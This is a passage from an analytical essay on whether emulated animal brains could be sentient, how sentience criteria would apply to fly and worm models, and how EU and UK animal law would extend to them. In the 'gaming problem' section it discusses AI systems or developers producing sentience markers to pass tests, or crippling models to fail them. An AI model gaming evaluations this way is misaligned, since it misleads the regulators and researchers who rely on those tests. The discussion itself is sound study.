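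I think Seth's case against perfect replacement parts is stronger than his case that life is necessary. The link between feeling and bodily control may well explain why animals came to have feelings, but it does not follow that nothing else could have them. Seth says his arguments do not disprove functionalism, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. If he is right about conventional computers, a species line never applies to the emulations that run on them, and using an emulated mouse can spare a real one without harming anybody's welfare.

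### Below the level of the neuron

The philosopher Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, objects more narrowly to the idea that copying a connectome is enough to copy a mind. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, and can switch a whole circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, they can affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations within minutes, probably without altering the wiring.

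Two brains with the same connectome could therefore be in very different states, one calm and the other terrified. The connectome's failure to capture this difference is a serious omission for anyone interested in sentience, because much of what is good or bad in experience lies in mood and motivation.

How strong the case is for giving a simulation the standing of its species depends on which theory of consciousness is true. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. According to higher-order theory, a state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it. An emulation could in principle reproduce either arrangement without the original chemistry. On the biological theory, which Block defends, consciousness requires the particular electrical and chemical machinery that brains use.

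One of Block's arguments draws on an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can report three or four letters from any row the experimenter picks afterwards, but only three or four in total if nobody picks a row. They seem to have seen all twelve, so Block infers that people experience more than they can report or use, which would be a problem for global workspace theory. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility.

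He thinks the functionalist's best reply is to become a "subneural functionalist", who holds that organisation is what matters but that the relevant organisation includes the chemistry, perhaps far below the level of the neuron. Chalmers's argument already allows for this, because he requires the replacement to duplicate smaller parts wherever they are relevant. The reply saves the principle but makes an emulation much harder to build. If an emulation had to match its original molecule for molecule, nobody could build one in the foreseeable future.

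So on the subneural view, a species line still carries over to a simulation, but only if the simulation is much more detailed than a complete wiring diagram. The worm models that omit neuropeptides would not qualify, and a model could probably meet the baseline for a minimal brain emulation and still not qualify. If Block is right, the line does not carry over to ordinary software, however detailed, for much the same reason as on Seth's view.

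The two sides could make some progress by experiment. Sandberg's list of conditions includes scale separation, and Seth describes recent methods for measuring it, which test whether details at a lower level improve predictions at a higher one. In a working computer they do not, because engineers design it that way. Nobody knows how far this is true of brains. If researchers found that they could predict neuron-level activity in a fly just as well without data on its chemistry, Mandelbaum's worry would be much weaker, though Seth could still say that the model was not alive.

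### The same program on different machines

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the machine running it rather than on the program. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, in a way that dividing the system would destroy. Much of the mammalian cortex is highly integrated in this sense, because its neurons act back on one another in dense loops. In a conventional processor, each transistor responds to only a few others at a time, so the theory's supporters argue that the chip amounts to many small pieces with very little integration. Running a mouse emulation would not change this, because although the program describes a richly connected brain, the chip has the same physical layout as when it runs a spreadsheet.

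A species line would then depend on the hardware. An emulated mouse running on ordinary processors would have no claim to the mouse's protection. It might have one on neuromorphic chips, which engineers model on nervous systems, if the chips' physical circuits reproduced the brain's loops. An inspector would have to examine the machine as well as the model, and a developer could change the emulation's status by moving it to a data centre with different chips.

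Functionalists can answer with a variation on the replacement argument. Chalmers allows the surgeons to hand each neuron's work to a distant computer that communicates with the brain by radio. Suppose they start with a brain made of separate chips, wired together like the original neurons, and gradually transfer the chips' work to one central processor. The signals and behaviour stay the same at every step, but if the theory is right, the experience fades to almost nothing. This is again the case of the person who sees grey and swears it is red. Supporters of the theory accept this result because they do not think behaviour is a reliable guide to consciousness in machines. Whether the result refutes the theory depends on how much weight one gives to the oddity of the fading case.

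Functionalists have their own difficulty in saying what counts as a part of a system. If we can divide a system however we like, the molecules in a bucket of water might briefly mirror the organisation of a brain. Derek Shiller, whose argument Seth summarises, proposes to rule this out by requiring, among other things, that a system's parts play their roles through their own causal powers. He argues that current neural network models fail such requirements and that non-biological systems in general may struggle to meet them. A functionalist who agrees would also need to examine the hardware before deciding whether an emulation inherits any of its species' standing.

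### If the evidence cannot settle it

An agnostic would say that we cannot choose between these views by studying more animals, because the organisation, the living tissue, the chemistry and the physical loops occur together in every animal. Crook's octopuses had all four, so her results fit the views of Chalmers, Seth, Mandelbaum and Tononi equally well. Further experiments on octopuses would strengthen the case that octopuses feel pain, but would not help us decide whether an emulated octopus does.

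An emulation would finally separate the organisation from the rest, but nobody would know how to interpret the result. Chalmers concedes that there is no "consciousness meter", and *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, lists among the things we do not know about consciousness "which entities have it, or how to test for it". Sandberg suggested to Live Science that we might get philosophically relevant information by emulating a human and asking the emulation whether it feels conscious. But a faithful copy of a person who says yes will also say yes whether or not it feels anything, because it copies the causes of the answer. An animal emulation cannot answer at all, and Chomanski notes that this may make its consciousness even harder to establish.

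For an agnostic, then, a species line can serve only as a precaution. Knowing which species was emulated does little to show that the emulation might be sentient, but it helps people design precautions, since anyone who wants to avoid hurting an emulated mouse can start from what hurts mice.

Under Birch's classifications, a faithful emulation of an adult fly would immediately raise the question of precautions, while even a perfect emulation of *C. elegans* would start only as an investigation priority. The fly emulation would still have to show markers of sentience itself, because Birch would not count it as a sentience candidate merely for being called a fly.

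### Multiplying two uncertainties

Someone who takes several of these arguments seriously can express the uncertainty in numbers. If an emulation can be sentient only when its species is, the chance that it is sentient equals the chance that the species is sentient multiplied by the chance that the emulation preserves whatever makes the species sentient.

This example compares a crude model of a mouse with a faithful model of a fly. The mouse model has the right number of neurons, but its makers mostly guessed the wiring from statistics. The fly model has an accurate connectome, many types of neuron, working neuromodulators and normal background activity. Neither model exists, and the figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

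| Model | Chance that the species is sentient | Chance that the model preserves what matters | Chance that the model is sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude mouse | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Faithful fly | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The fly model is about six times as likely to be sentient as the mouse model, although an actual mouse is more than three times as likely to be sentient as an actual fly. The two models would be equally likely to be sentient only if the mouse model's chance of preserving what matters rose from 1% to a little over 6%.

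Readers who are certain of one of the views above can put their own figures in the middle column. Someone certain of Seth's view would put zero in both places. A functionalist who is equally certain would put 100% for a perfect emulation, making it as likely to be sentient as the animal.

The middle figure in the multiplication must be the chance that the model preserves what matters *if the species is sentient*. Suppose you think sentience is equally likely to depend on organisation or on living tissue. If it depends on organisation, you think there is a 20% chance that flies are sentient and a 40% chance that the faithful model preserves what matters. If it depends on living tissue, you give flies a 40% chance and the model none. The averages are 30% and 20%, as in the table, and their product is 6%. But the model can be sentient only if sentience depends on organisation, so its chance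 is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%. On these assumptions, learning that flies feel pain would make you more confident that sentience needs living tissue, and so less confident that the model preserves what matters.

If you are equally sure under both views that mice are sentient, the crude mouse stays at 0.95%, so the fly model is still about four times as likely to feel something. This ranking considers only likelihood. Someone who thinks a mouse can suffer more than about four times as badly as a fly should still worry more about the crude mouse, and the number of copies a laboratory runs would matter too. But if the aim is to protect the model more likely to be sentient, the European list has these two the wrong way round, since it includes the mouse and leaves out the fly.

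## Applying the eight sentience criteria to a simulated brain

We could test an emulation directly instead of inferring its status from its species. The eight criteria from the 2021 LSE review are the obvious tests to try, since they have already led one country to change its law and researchers have applied them to animals as different as octopuses and flies.

When a simulated brain meets the criteria, that is mainly evidence that it is a good copy. When an injured octopus guards its arm, the experimenter learns something about octopuses, because the animal might not have done so. A good enough copy of that octopus will guard its simulated arm whether or not it feels anything, just as an emulated person will say yes when asked about being conscious. A pass raises the chance that the model preserves whatever matters for sentience, but it doesn't help us decide whether a program can feel.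 A failure can be more useful, because it may reveal something that the makers left out.

### Nociceptors, brain regions and pathways

To find nociceptors in an animal, experimenters press, heat or chemically irritate its tissue and look for nerve cells that respond when the stimulus is strong enough to do damage. Finding these cells shows that the animal can detect harm, which it might do without feeling anything.

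The nociceptor criterion cannot be applied to most brain models, because nociceptors are in the body and the models start where the nerves enter the brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), for example, simulates a taste of sugar by making the sugar-sensing neurons fire directly, at between 10 and 200 times a second. Testing for nociceptors would require a simulated skin and equations that turn heat or pressure into firing. Someone would also have to decide what counts as damage, since a simulated flame does no damage unless the program includes tissue that can burn. Meeting the criterion would show that the programmers had included a harm detector, which is easy to do and provides little evidence about sentience.

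The second criterion asks whether an animal has brain regions that combine information from different senses. In an emulation, researchers could stimulate two senses and look for neurons that respond to both. Shiu and colleagues did something similar with two tastes. Sugar activated 377 neurons in their model, water activated 391, and 250 neurons responded to both. The same method would work for taste and touch.

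The third criterion asks whether nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions. With a complete connectome, a computer can search for a route, which would have settled what the LSE reviewers had to leave open about the squid's vertical lobe. But a route does not guarantee that a signal gets through. Two groups of touch neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Shiu and colleagues found that in the model only the group with 103 synapses strongly activated the grooming neuron, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. The other group probably also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. A test of this criterion should therefore run the model and check whether signals from the nociceptors reach those regions.

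If researchers judge the criteria for brain regions and pathways by anatomy alone, an emulation built from a complete connectome meets them before anyone runs it. The result repeats what anatomists already knew about the animal, and it would be the same if a bug stopped every simulated neuron from firing.

### Giving a program a painkiller

The fourth criterion is whether drugs or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues include antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs as well as painkillers.

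A program cannot absorb a drug, so programmers would have to work out what the drug does to a neuron and change the equations to match. Lidocaine stops nerve cells from firing by blocking their sodium channels, but the neurons in the fly model have none. The nearest equivalent would be to switch off the neurons that detect harm. The model would then stop reacting to harm, but any program stops reacting to an input that is removed, so meeting the criterion this way would not be evidence of sentience.

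A worthwhile test would need a model that includes the drug's targets. The worm model BAAIWorm includes ion channels, so researchers could try a channel blocker on it. Antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs are harder to test because they act through neuromodulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues say most models leave out. If modellers added neuromodulators and their receptors from molecular data, without using results from drug experiments, they could simulate a range of doses and compare the effects with those in real animals. A close match would be good evidence that the emulation had captured some of the chemistry that Mandelbaum says a connectome leaves out.

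Leaving out this chemistry has already caused errors in a much simpler behaviour. The fly model predicted that Usnea neurons were neither necessary nor sufficient for a fly to extend its proboscis towards sugar, but experiments on real flies had shown that they were both. Shiu and colleagues suspected that these neurons work by releasing neuropeptides, which the model does not represent. When they disrupted, only in Usnea neurons, a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing the neurons.

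Anaesthetic tests would be easier to interpret in an emulation than in an animal. Local anaesthetics affect how insects move and learn as well as how they respond to harm, so an insect that stops reacting may just be sluggish. In an emulation, a programmer could apply the simulated drug only to the harm pathway.

### Weighing harm against reward

To meet the fifth criterion, an animal must weigh harm against reward flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares the two on a common scale. Hungry flies, for instance, are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Decapitated flies can still jump but do not show this difference, so the difference depends on the brain.

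An equivalent test could run the bumblebee experiment with heated feeders on a virtual fly. The emulation would need a simulated body and some form of hunger, since without hunger it would have no reason to tolerate heat to get sugar.

The existing fly model has neither, but it does something that looks like a trade-off. Sugar activates the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, and a bitter taste reduces its firing. Strong bitter input stops the firing even when the sugar signal is strong. Another group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, can cancel the effect of weak sugar but not of strong sugar. When Shiu and colleagues activated the same taste neurons in real flies and offered them weak and strong sugar solutions, the flies behaved as the model had predicted.

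The prediction is impressive, but it would be weak evidence that the model meets the criterion. A bitter taste is not an injury, and the model does not choose between options or remember them. In both the model and the fly, bitter signals act on the neurons just before the motor neurons, holding the proboscis back while another input pushes it out. This only balances two inputs, which a set of kitchen scales also does. Passing the full bumblebee test would be stronger evidence, because the bees were choosing from memory.

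### Tending a wound

An animal meets the sixth criterion if it responds to an injury by protecting the injured part of its body. To test an emulation, programmers would damage one part of its simulated body and check whether the emulation guards or grooms that part, and whether it keeps doing so after the damage stops.

The fly's connectome already contains much of the wiring for this. If something bends a bristle on a fly's head, the fly sweeps a leg across that spot. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, traced the connections of these bristle neurons in the brain and found that neurons from different parts of the head feed into different parallel pathways. Some neurons in those pathways trigger grooming of a particular part of the head. A faithful copy of the wiring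 should therefore be able to direct a leg to roughly the right place.

However, that study concerned touch and dust. Wiping dust off an eye does not require a fly to treat the eye as hurt, since a simple circuit could direct the leg to the right place. To meet the criterion, the emulation would have to treat an injury differently from dust and keep track of the injury. It is hard to see how a model could keep track of an injury if its synapses never change and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them.

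If an embodied fly like the one from Eon Systems guarded a damaged antenna, researchers would also have to find out how much of the guarding came from the copied brain and how much from the trained controllers that move the legs.

### Learning to avoid harm and seek relief

To meet the seventh criterion, an animal must learn from harm. Crump and colleagues specify that the learning must go beyond the simplest conditioning, in which a single signal overlaps in time with the harmful event. An experimenter could present a virtual smell, wait, give the emulation a simulated shock, and later test whether it avoids the smell.

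The fly model will fail this test because its connection strengths are fixed. It will respond to the smell after a hundred shocks just as it did before the first. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on how much their connections can change. Static networks get the lowest grade, followed by models with short-term changes, models whose synapses strengthen or weaken according to the timing of spikes, and models that can grow and remove connections. A model needs lasting changes in its synapses to remember a shock the next day.

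The eighth criterion, valuing a painkiller when injured, combines most of the earlier difficulties. Repeating Crook's octopus experiment in software would require a simulated body with a lasting injury, a virtual arena with several chambers, a simulated anaesthetic and synapses that can learn. Running the same test on uninjured copies would show whether the drug was attractive in itself.

The choice of drug also matters. In a 2017 study, injured honeybees did not drink more morphine than uninjured ones. Crump and colleagues give this result little weight, because insects have no opioid receptors for morphine to act on. The experimenters also offered the morphine and plain feeders at the same time, so even an animal that felt relief might not have known which feeder had caused it. A test on an emulation could fail for the same reasons.

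A pass would show that the emulation treats its injured state as something to escape, even when nothing new is harming it. This would probably be the most persuasive of the eight results. But a programmer could write a few lines of code that move a dot towards wherever a number labelled "damage" falls fastest, and few people would think the dot was in pain. The emulation's pass would be more convincing than the dot's only if its behaviour came from the copied brain rather than from code written to produce it.

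### The fly on all eight criteria

Gibbons and colleagues judged that adult flies meet six of the eight criteria. Crump and colleagues repeat that total without listing the six, so for each criterion the table gives the type of evidence available instead of a verdict. The right-hand column covers a model like Shiu's, with fixed connections and simplified neurons.

| Criterion | Evidence in real flies and other insects | Fixed-weight fly model |
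|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Insects have them for pressure, chemicals and heat | Cannot pass: no body or receptors |
| Integrative brain regions | Present in the adult insects studied | Passes by copying |
| Connecting pathways | Present in the adult insects studied | Wiring partly copied, signals from harm untested |
| Response to drugs | An anti-anxiety drug makes flies avoid light less; results with anaesthetics are harder to interpret | Cannot pass: no drug targets or neuromodulators |
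| Trade-offs | Hungry flies tolerate more heat | Balances sugar against bitter; harm untested |
| Protecting an injury | Flies groom the spot that was touched; hornworm caterpillars tend an injured leg | Some wiring copied; untested, and needs a body |
| Learning from harm | Flies learn to avoid a smell paired with a shock | Cannot pass: connections never change |
| Valuing a painkiller | Barely studied in insects | Cannot pass: no drugs or learning |

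The model clearly meets one criterion and might meet a second if a harm signal reached the right regions. Meeting two criteria would count as "some evidence" of sentience on the LSE scale, but the scale would overstate the evidence because both results would come from the model's wiring diagram. A version of the scale for emulations should leave out the criteria that copying guarantees and set new thresholds for the rest.

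The failures are also hard to interpret. A person who can no longer form lasting memories can still be in pain, so a model with fixed connections could fail both learning criteria and still, in principle, feel something from moment to moment. Meeting the criteria is evidence of sentience, but an animal can feel without meeting them. We learn something about crabs when one fails a well-designed learning test, but the fly model's failure only confirms that its programmers chose fixed connections.

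The model's omissions make it less likely to preserve what matters for sentience, particularly if feelings depend on neuromodulators. But we could have learned this by reading the code, without running any tests.

### The gaming problem

Birch warns that an AI system or its designer may learn which behaviours people treat as signs of sentience and produce them for that reason. He calls this the gaming problem. For instance, a language model trained on human text has learned from many descriptions of pain, so its complaints are poor evidence that it is suffering. Birch recommends discounting any marker that we have reason to think a system or its designer has gamed.

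Animals do not raise this problem, because behaviours such as crabs guarding their wounds existed before the criteria were written. An emulation built only from anatomy would mostly avoid it too. For example, Shiu and colleagues did not train their model on any behaviour, and the one number they tuned could not have encoded which neurons control grooming.

Other models involve more fitting. Shiu and colleagues contrast their method with training a network to perform a task, which in one fly model meant adjusting 734 numbers. The BAAIWorm team adjusted their model's synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and the simZFish team used behavioural recordings to set up their model. None of these researchers was trying to fake sentience, but if modellers keep adjusting an emulation until it guards its injuries as a real animal does, the guarding is no longer evidence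 that the copied brain produces it. The adjustments may have produced the behaviour in some other way, much as the language model learns to imitate the diarist.

The gaming problem therefore does arise for emulations, but it depends on which data the modellers used. Fitting a model to recordings of injured animals would spoil a test of wound-tending, but using recordings of walking does little to undermine a test with painkillers. Developers could avoid much of this problem by keeping all data on injuries, drugs and learned avoidance out of the fitting, and by recording what they used. An outside examiner could then test the model on behaviour absent from the fitting data.

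A developer might also want its model to fail the criteria. If passing brought a licensing requirement, the easiest way to avoid it would be to freeze the model's synapses or leave out its body. The model would then fail several criteria even if it could feel. Discounting suspicious passes would not solve this problem. A regulator would have to ask why the model lacks the parts it would need to pass, and whether the developer has another version that includes them.

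For AI in general, Birch suggests looking below behaviour for what he calls deep computational markers, which he would take from theories of consciousness such as global workspace theory. He would treat an AI system as a sentience candidate if it had learned to recreate these features without anyone deliberately building them in. An emulation would be an odd case, because it would copy its workspace from a brain. That seems to be at least as good evidence as learning it, since nobody would have added the workspace to pass the test. The test is less useful for an emulated fly, because we would first need to know whether real flies have a workspace.

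### A trade-off with a known circuit

Examiners could trace every behaviour of an emulation to particular neurons. Scientists have already done this for one of the trade-offs made by the nematode *C. elegans*. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, say that the worm meets five of the eight criteria, missing only connecting pathways, wound-tending and valuing painkillers. That would put it level with true crabs on the LSE scale. Zalucki and colleagues assume that worms are conscious only for the sake of argument, to find the neurons that would have to produce the experience.

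The trade-off involves octanol, a chemical whose smell repels worms. A feeding worm stops soon after it meets dilute octanol, backs up a little and moves forward again. A hungry worm keeps going for longer, as if tolerating the smell for a chance of food, then stops and turns away to search elsewhere.

Researchers worked out the circuit by destroying, silencing or activating neurons. A pair of sensory neurons called ASH detects the octanol, and worms without them ignore the smell. Another pair, AWC, responds to the smell of food. Both pairs send signals to neurons called AIB, which connect through another relay to the neurons that drive the worm backwards. When researchers destroyed AIB, hungry worms stopped as quickly as fed ones.

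Hunger acts through the chemical serotonin. Bacteria, the worm's food, cause neurons in its throat to release serotonin, which makes ASH respond more strongly to octanol. Worms without food behaved as if they were feeding when researchers gave them serotonin, and feeding worms behaved as if they had no food when researchers removed serotonin from their throat neurons.

The whole trade-off therefore takes five types of neuron and a few chemicals. Zalucki and colleagues argue that the circuit is organised much like parts of the human spinal cord, retina and primary visual cortex, and they think none of these is enough to produce experience. They conclude that trade-offs are not sufficient evidence of sentience.

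The resemblance is fairly loose. It rests mainly on layers of neurons and feedback between them, and Zalucki and colleagues acknowledge that feedback connections are a majority in the visual pathway but a minority in the worm. They also suggest that once we know the circuit behind a behaviour, there may be nothing left for experience to explain. But if neuroscientists traced every neuron between a burn and a scream, we would not conclude that burns don't hurt. Accepting this reasoning would also mean rejecting every behavioural test on an emulation in advance, even a perfect emulation of a person, because all its circuits would be open to inspection.

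The details of the worm's circuit are a better reason for doubt. Hunger acts partly on the neurons that detect octanol, so a hungry worm may carry on partly because it smells less octanol. The LSE reviewers worried about this explanation when they assessed cuttlefish, and the worm's behaviour would probably not meet their requirement for a common currency. AIB does combine the two signals, so a reduced sense of smell does not fully explain the behaviour, but this is still much less than the bumblebees did from memory. Zalucki and colleagues object that a stricter definition of flexible behaviour just changes the standard after the fact, but the criterion already required a common currency.

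A trade-off can therefore remain persuasive after we know its circuit, if the circuit does what the test was meant to detect. The worm's circuit mostly doesn't do that. This suggests that examiners who find a trade-off in an emulation should check how it works before counting it as a pass.

### Tests that only software allows

In a running model, researchers can read the activity of every neuron at every moment, which nobody has done in any animal. This would help them tell apart two explanations that predict the same behaviour, as in the case of the hungry cuttlefish. If hunger dulls the animal's senses, its sensory neurons will fire less. If the animal is weighing food against danger, those neurons should fire as before and the change should appear deeper in the brain, perhaps in neurons that respond to both food and danger.

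Shiu and colleagues compared the neurons that responded to sugar with those that responded to bitter and found only two in common. This small overlap makes it unlikely that the model compares the two tastes in a common currency, and supports the view that its apparent trade-off comes from opposing effects on the same motor neuron. An experimenter who watched only the proboscis could not have distinguished these two explanations.

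Researchers can also save the state of a model and run it again with one change. Crook had to compare different octopuses, which may have differed in more than their injections. An emulated octopus could receive the acid in one run and the salt solution in another, with the same starting state and random numbers, so any difference in its behaviour would come from the injection. The comparison would cover only that one animal, however, and repeating identical runs would add no information about it or other octopuses.

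The most useful new test may be to remove or scramble one component at a time. Shiu and colleagues individually silenced the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar and measured the effect on proboscis movement. They identified 47 neurons that could trigger the movement, 14 of which were also necessary for it. Strong sugar input activated the motor neuron in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they shuffled the connection strengths.

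An examiner could check each behavioural criterion in the same way, by shuffling the connections in the emulated brain and repeating the test. If an embodied fly still tended an injured antenna after the shuffle, the behaviour must come from the trained controllers or some other addition, and should not count as a pass. This check, which is impossible with a live animal, would catch much of the gaming that comes from fitting. Examiners could also add components. If an emulation responded realistically to antidepressants only after its makers had added serotonin, we would know that serotonin mattered for that marker, though not whether it mattered for feeling.

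These methods can show that the right mechanism produced a behaviour, which is more than we know about most animals that have met the criteria. They cannot detect feeling, so they would not settle the dispute between Seth and the functionalists.

Testing could also harm the emulation. Four of the criteria, from trade-offs to valuing painkillers, require the examiner to hurt or threaten it, and a thorough examiner would do so many times. If the emulation can suffer, a thousand identical runs might cause a thousand injuries, though only the first would produce new evidence. It would make sense to begin with tests that need no injury, such as tracing pathways and seeing how the emulation weighs sugar against bitter tastes, and to simulate wounds only in models that have the chemistry and changeable synapses needed to pass.

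## What legal protection requires and what it would mean for software

If a legislature gave an emulated mouse the same legal protection as a real one, the developer's duties would depend on which law the legislature extended. Britain's sentience act would impose none, while the European directive would govern nearly every stage of an experiment, from the application to the animal's death.

### A duty on ministers

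The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* allows the Animal Sentience Committee, whose members the Secretary of State appoints, to report on whether ministers are giving "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. The committee may also recommend changes (section 2). The Secretary of State must lay a response before Parliament within three months, not counting Parliament's longer breaks (section 3).

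The committee does not have to report on any particular policy, and a minister who responds on time can reject all its recommendations.

Extending this act to emulations would be fairly easy, because the committee can ask whether ministers considered a risk without knowing exactly what would hurt a program. If the government funded a project to emulate mouse brains, the committee could ask whether ministers had considered the emulations' welfare. But the act wouldn't restrict how a company treated an emulated mouse it had paid for itself.

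### Getting permission for an experiment

Before approving a project under the European Union directive, the authority weighs its harm against its benefit, checks that it is scientifically justified, assigns each procedure a severity class (Articles 36 to 38), and checks that the laboratory has followed the Three Rs (Article 4). The Three Rs are replacement (using methods without live animals wherever possible), reduction (using as few animals as the project allows), and refinement (changing the methods and care so that the animals suffer as little as possible). An authorisation lasts at most five years (Article 40).

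Much of this could carry over to software, since a developer can describe a planned run and its purpose in an application, just as a laboratory can describe an operation. *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) suggests that something like the Three Rs might guide research on some digital creatures, but warns against assuming that what suits animals will suit digital minds. The authority would need different experts. Under the directive, it is to consider expertise in veterinary practice and animal husbandry, but judging an emulation would take people who can read its code and compare its activity with a living brain's.

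The laboratory must also get new approval for any change to the project that may harm the animals' welfare (Article 44). This duty would matter more for software, because programmers might alter an emulation every week. An update that added working dopamine or changeable synapses could make the emulation more capable of suffering, so it should probably need approval even if the planned experiment stayed the same.

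The directive covers only science and teaching, so its rules would not apply to an emulated mouse that a company put in a video game, however badly the players treated it.

### Anaesthesia and virtual painkillers

Article 14 requires researchers to use anaesthesia unless it is inappropriate, for instance because it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. They must always use it when inflicting serious injuries that may cause severe pain. They must also give painkillers to any animal that might be in pain when the anaesthetic wears off, provided the painkillers are compatible with the experiment.

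Sandberg told Live Science that his proposed equivalent is to give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave pain systems out of the model. He thinks virtual painkillers could be much better than real ones, because a programmer could remove the signals that correspond to pain. A simulated drug would not wear off unexpectedly or damage the liver.

Ars Technica points out that this assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. An emulated mouse that felt no pain might still be frightened, hungry or bored. Sandberg's other proposals partly meet this objection. According to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on one of his talks, he also wants researchers to give emulations a good quality of life, which may require making virtual environments more interesting. The directive similarly requires that live animals have suitable accommodation,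 food and care, with as few restrictions as possible on their natural behaviour (Article 33).

Removing pain signals would also make the emulation a less accurate copy. This might not matter in a study of eyesight, but it would ruin a test of a new painkiller. Researchers who use live animals face the same conflict, and Article 14 resolves it in favour of the experiment unless the injury is serious.

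The article also forbids researchers from giving an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless they also give it adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. Without this rule, researchers could operate on a paralysed animal that felt pain but couldn't show it. A programmer could do the same to an emulated mouse by disconnecting its brain from its virtual body. The mouse would stop squealing and limping, but its brain might be in the same state as before.

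The directive covers animals even when they are anaesthetised (Article 1(2)), so a developer who claimed to have removed an emulation's pain signals would still need authorisation. This seems right, because somebody ought to check that the removal worked.

### Severity and speed

The directive has four severity classes: mild, moderate, severe and non-recovery (Article 15). Non-recovery is for procedures on an animal that never wakes from general anaesthesia. An authority could begin by giving a simulated injury the same class as the real one. If cutting a particular nerve is classed as severe for a mouse, it would be classed as severe for an emulated mouse too.

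This approach fails for harms that no live mouse can suffer. A programmer could delete half of an emulation's memories, run its brain without a body, or make the neurons for fear fire continuously. The authority would have to classify these procedures without experience of similar ones, perhaps by comparing the emulation's neural activity with recordings from distressed animals. Laboratories must also report the actual severity of their procedures every year, not just the severity they predicted (Article 54). This might be easier with emulations, since a laboratory could record all of an emulation's neural activity.

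An emulation also need not run at the speed of the animal. Ars Technica reports that software brains could easily run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, an emulation left in pain for one hour of real time would go through about 114 years of it. Even at a thousand times normal speed, the directive's daily check on the animals' living conditions would have to take place every 86 seconds. It would make sense to measure all the directive's time limits in simulated time and have software do the checking.

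The directive also sets an upper limit on suffering (Article 15(2)). It bans procedures that would put an animal through severe pain or distress if this will probably go on for a long time and "cannot be ameliorated". A regulator could apply this limit to emulations even if developers object that someone can always pause the program. A researcher can also end a live mouse's pain by killing it, but this presumably does not count as ameliorating the pain, or the limit would hardly ever apply to mice. The regulator could treat pausing the same way and ask how long the emulation would suffer if the experiment went ahead as planned.

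### Resetting an emulation

Article 16 restricts researchers' reuse of an animal when an unused one could take its place. The earlier procedures must have been mild or moderate, the animal must have fully recovered, and the new procedure must not be severe. A veterinarian must also consider the animal's lifetime experience. The authority can make an exception for an animal that has been through one severe procedure, but the new procedure still cannot be severe.

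A reset emulation would meet the recovery condition better than any animal could. If a laboratory saves the emulation before injuring it and later restores the saved version, the restored emulation will have no wound and no memory of one. It would still fail the condition on the severity of earlier procedures if the erased run counted as part of its history. If that run did not count, the laboratory could injure the same emulation repeatedly for years, with each use officially treated as the first.

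The stricter reading seems better, because erasing the memory of an injury does not undo the pain. The reuse rule keeps bad experiences from accumulating in one animal, and resetting a mouse does the same. But each run still adds to the total suffering, and a regulator would want some limit on that.

### Pausing and deleting

The directive allows laboratories to kill animals and sometimes requires it. A competent person must kill the animal with as little pain as possible, using a method approved for the species (Article 6). When a procedure ends, the laboratory must kill any animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain (Article 17).

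The duty to kill painlessly is the easiest to transfer to software, because stopping a program need not hurt. It is harder to say what an emulation loses when it is stopped. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it may involve suffering, and partly because it permanently ends experience and identity. But an emulation could be destroyed and then restored from a backup without its most recent memories, a "partial death" that he thinks seems less bad. On this view, deleting a copy that has run for a day destroys a day of experience if the laboratory keeps the original, while deleting the last copy is much closer to an ordinary death.

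*What if software could suffer?*, a MercatorNet article sceptical of the whole subject, questions whether an emulation is dead if identical copies of it exist. A regulator who followed the directive would not need to answer, because the directive covers how laboratory animals are killed and seldom addresses whether they should be. Human emulations would be different. The article quotes Sandberg as writing that if we may not unplug a biological human, we may not unplug the emulated counterpart either, which could leave us with many emulated "patients" who have no realistic chance of a cure.

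Under the directive, pausing an emulation would count as neither keeping it alive nor killing it. A paused emulation computes nothing, so it presumably feels nothing, but if it was in pain when the laboratory paused it, the pain will resume when anyone restarts it. Sandberg asks whether we should pull the plug on human emulations or store them indefinitely. For an injured mouse emulation, deleting the saved file would be closer to what Article 17 requires than storing it, since anyone who obtained the file could copy and restart it. The directive applies to an animal until it is killed, rehomed or released, so a laboratory that kept the file would remain responsible for it as long as the file existed.

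### One mouse or a thousand

Copying raises the most difficult problem. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral claims of artificial minds, notes that one of software's most basic features is how easily and quickly it can be copied exactly. The expense of breeding, housing and feeding a thousand mice gives a laboratory a reason to use fewer, but a thousand copies of an emulated mouse would need only computer time.

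Suppose a laboratory has emulated one mouse and wants to study a severe nerve injury. It starts 1,000 copies from the same saved state, gives them all the same injury, and feeds each copy different random numbers so that their neurons do not fire identically. It runs the copies for one simulated day without pain relief, then deletes them. The table shows how the directive's rules would apply if the copies counted as one animal or as 1,000.

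| Rule | Counted as one animal | Counted as 1,000 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing harm against benefit (Article 38) | One mouse in severe pain for a day | 1,000 mice in severe pain for a day |
| Reduction (Articles 4 and 13) | No smaller number is possible | The laboratory must explain why 50 copies would not be enough |
| Reuse (Article 16) | Every run after the first may be illegal | No copy is used twice |
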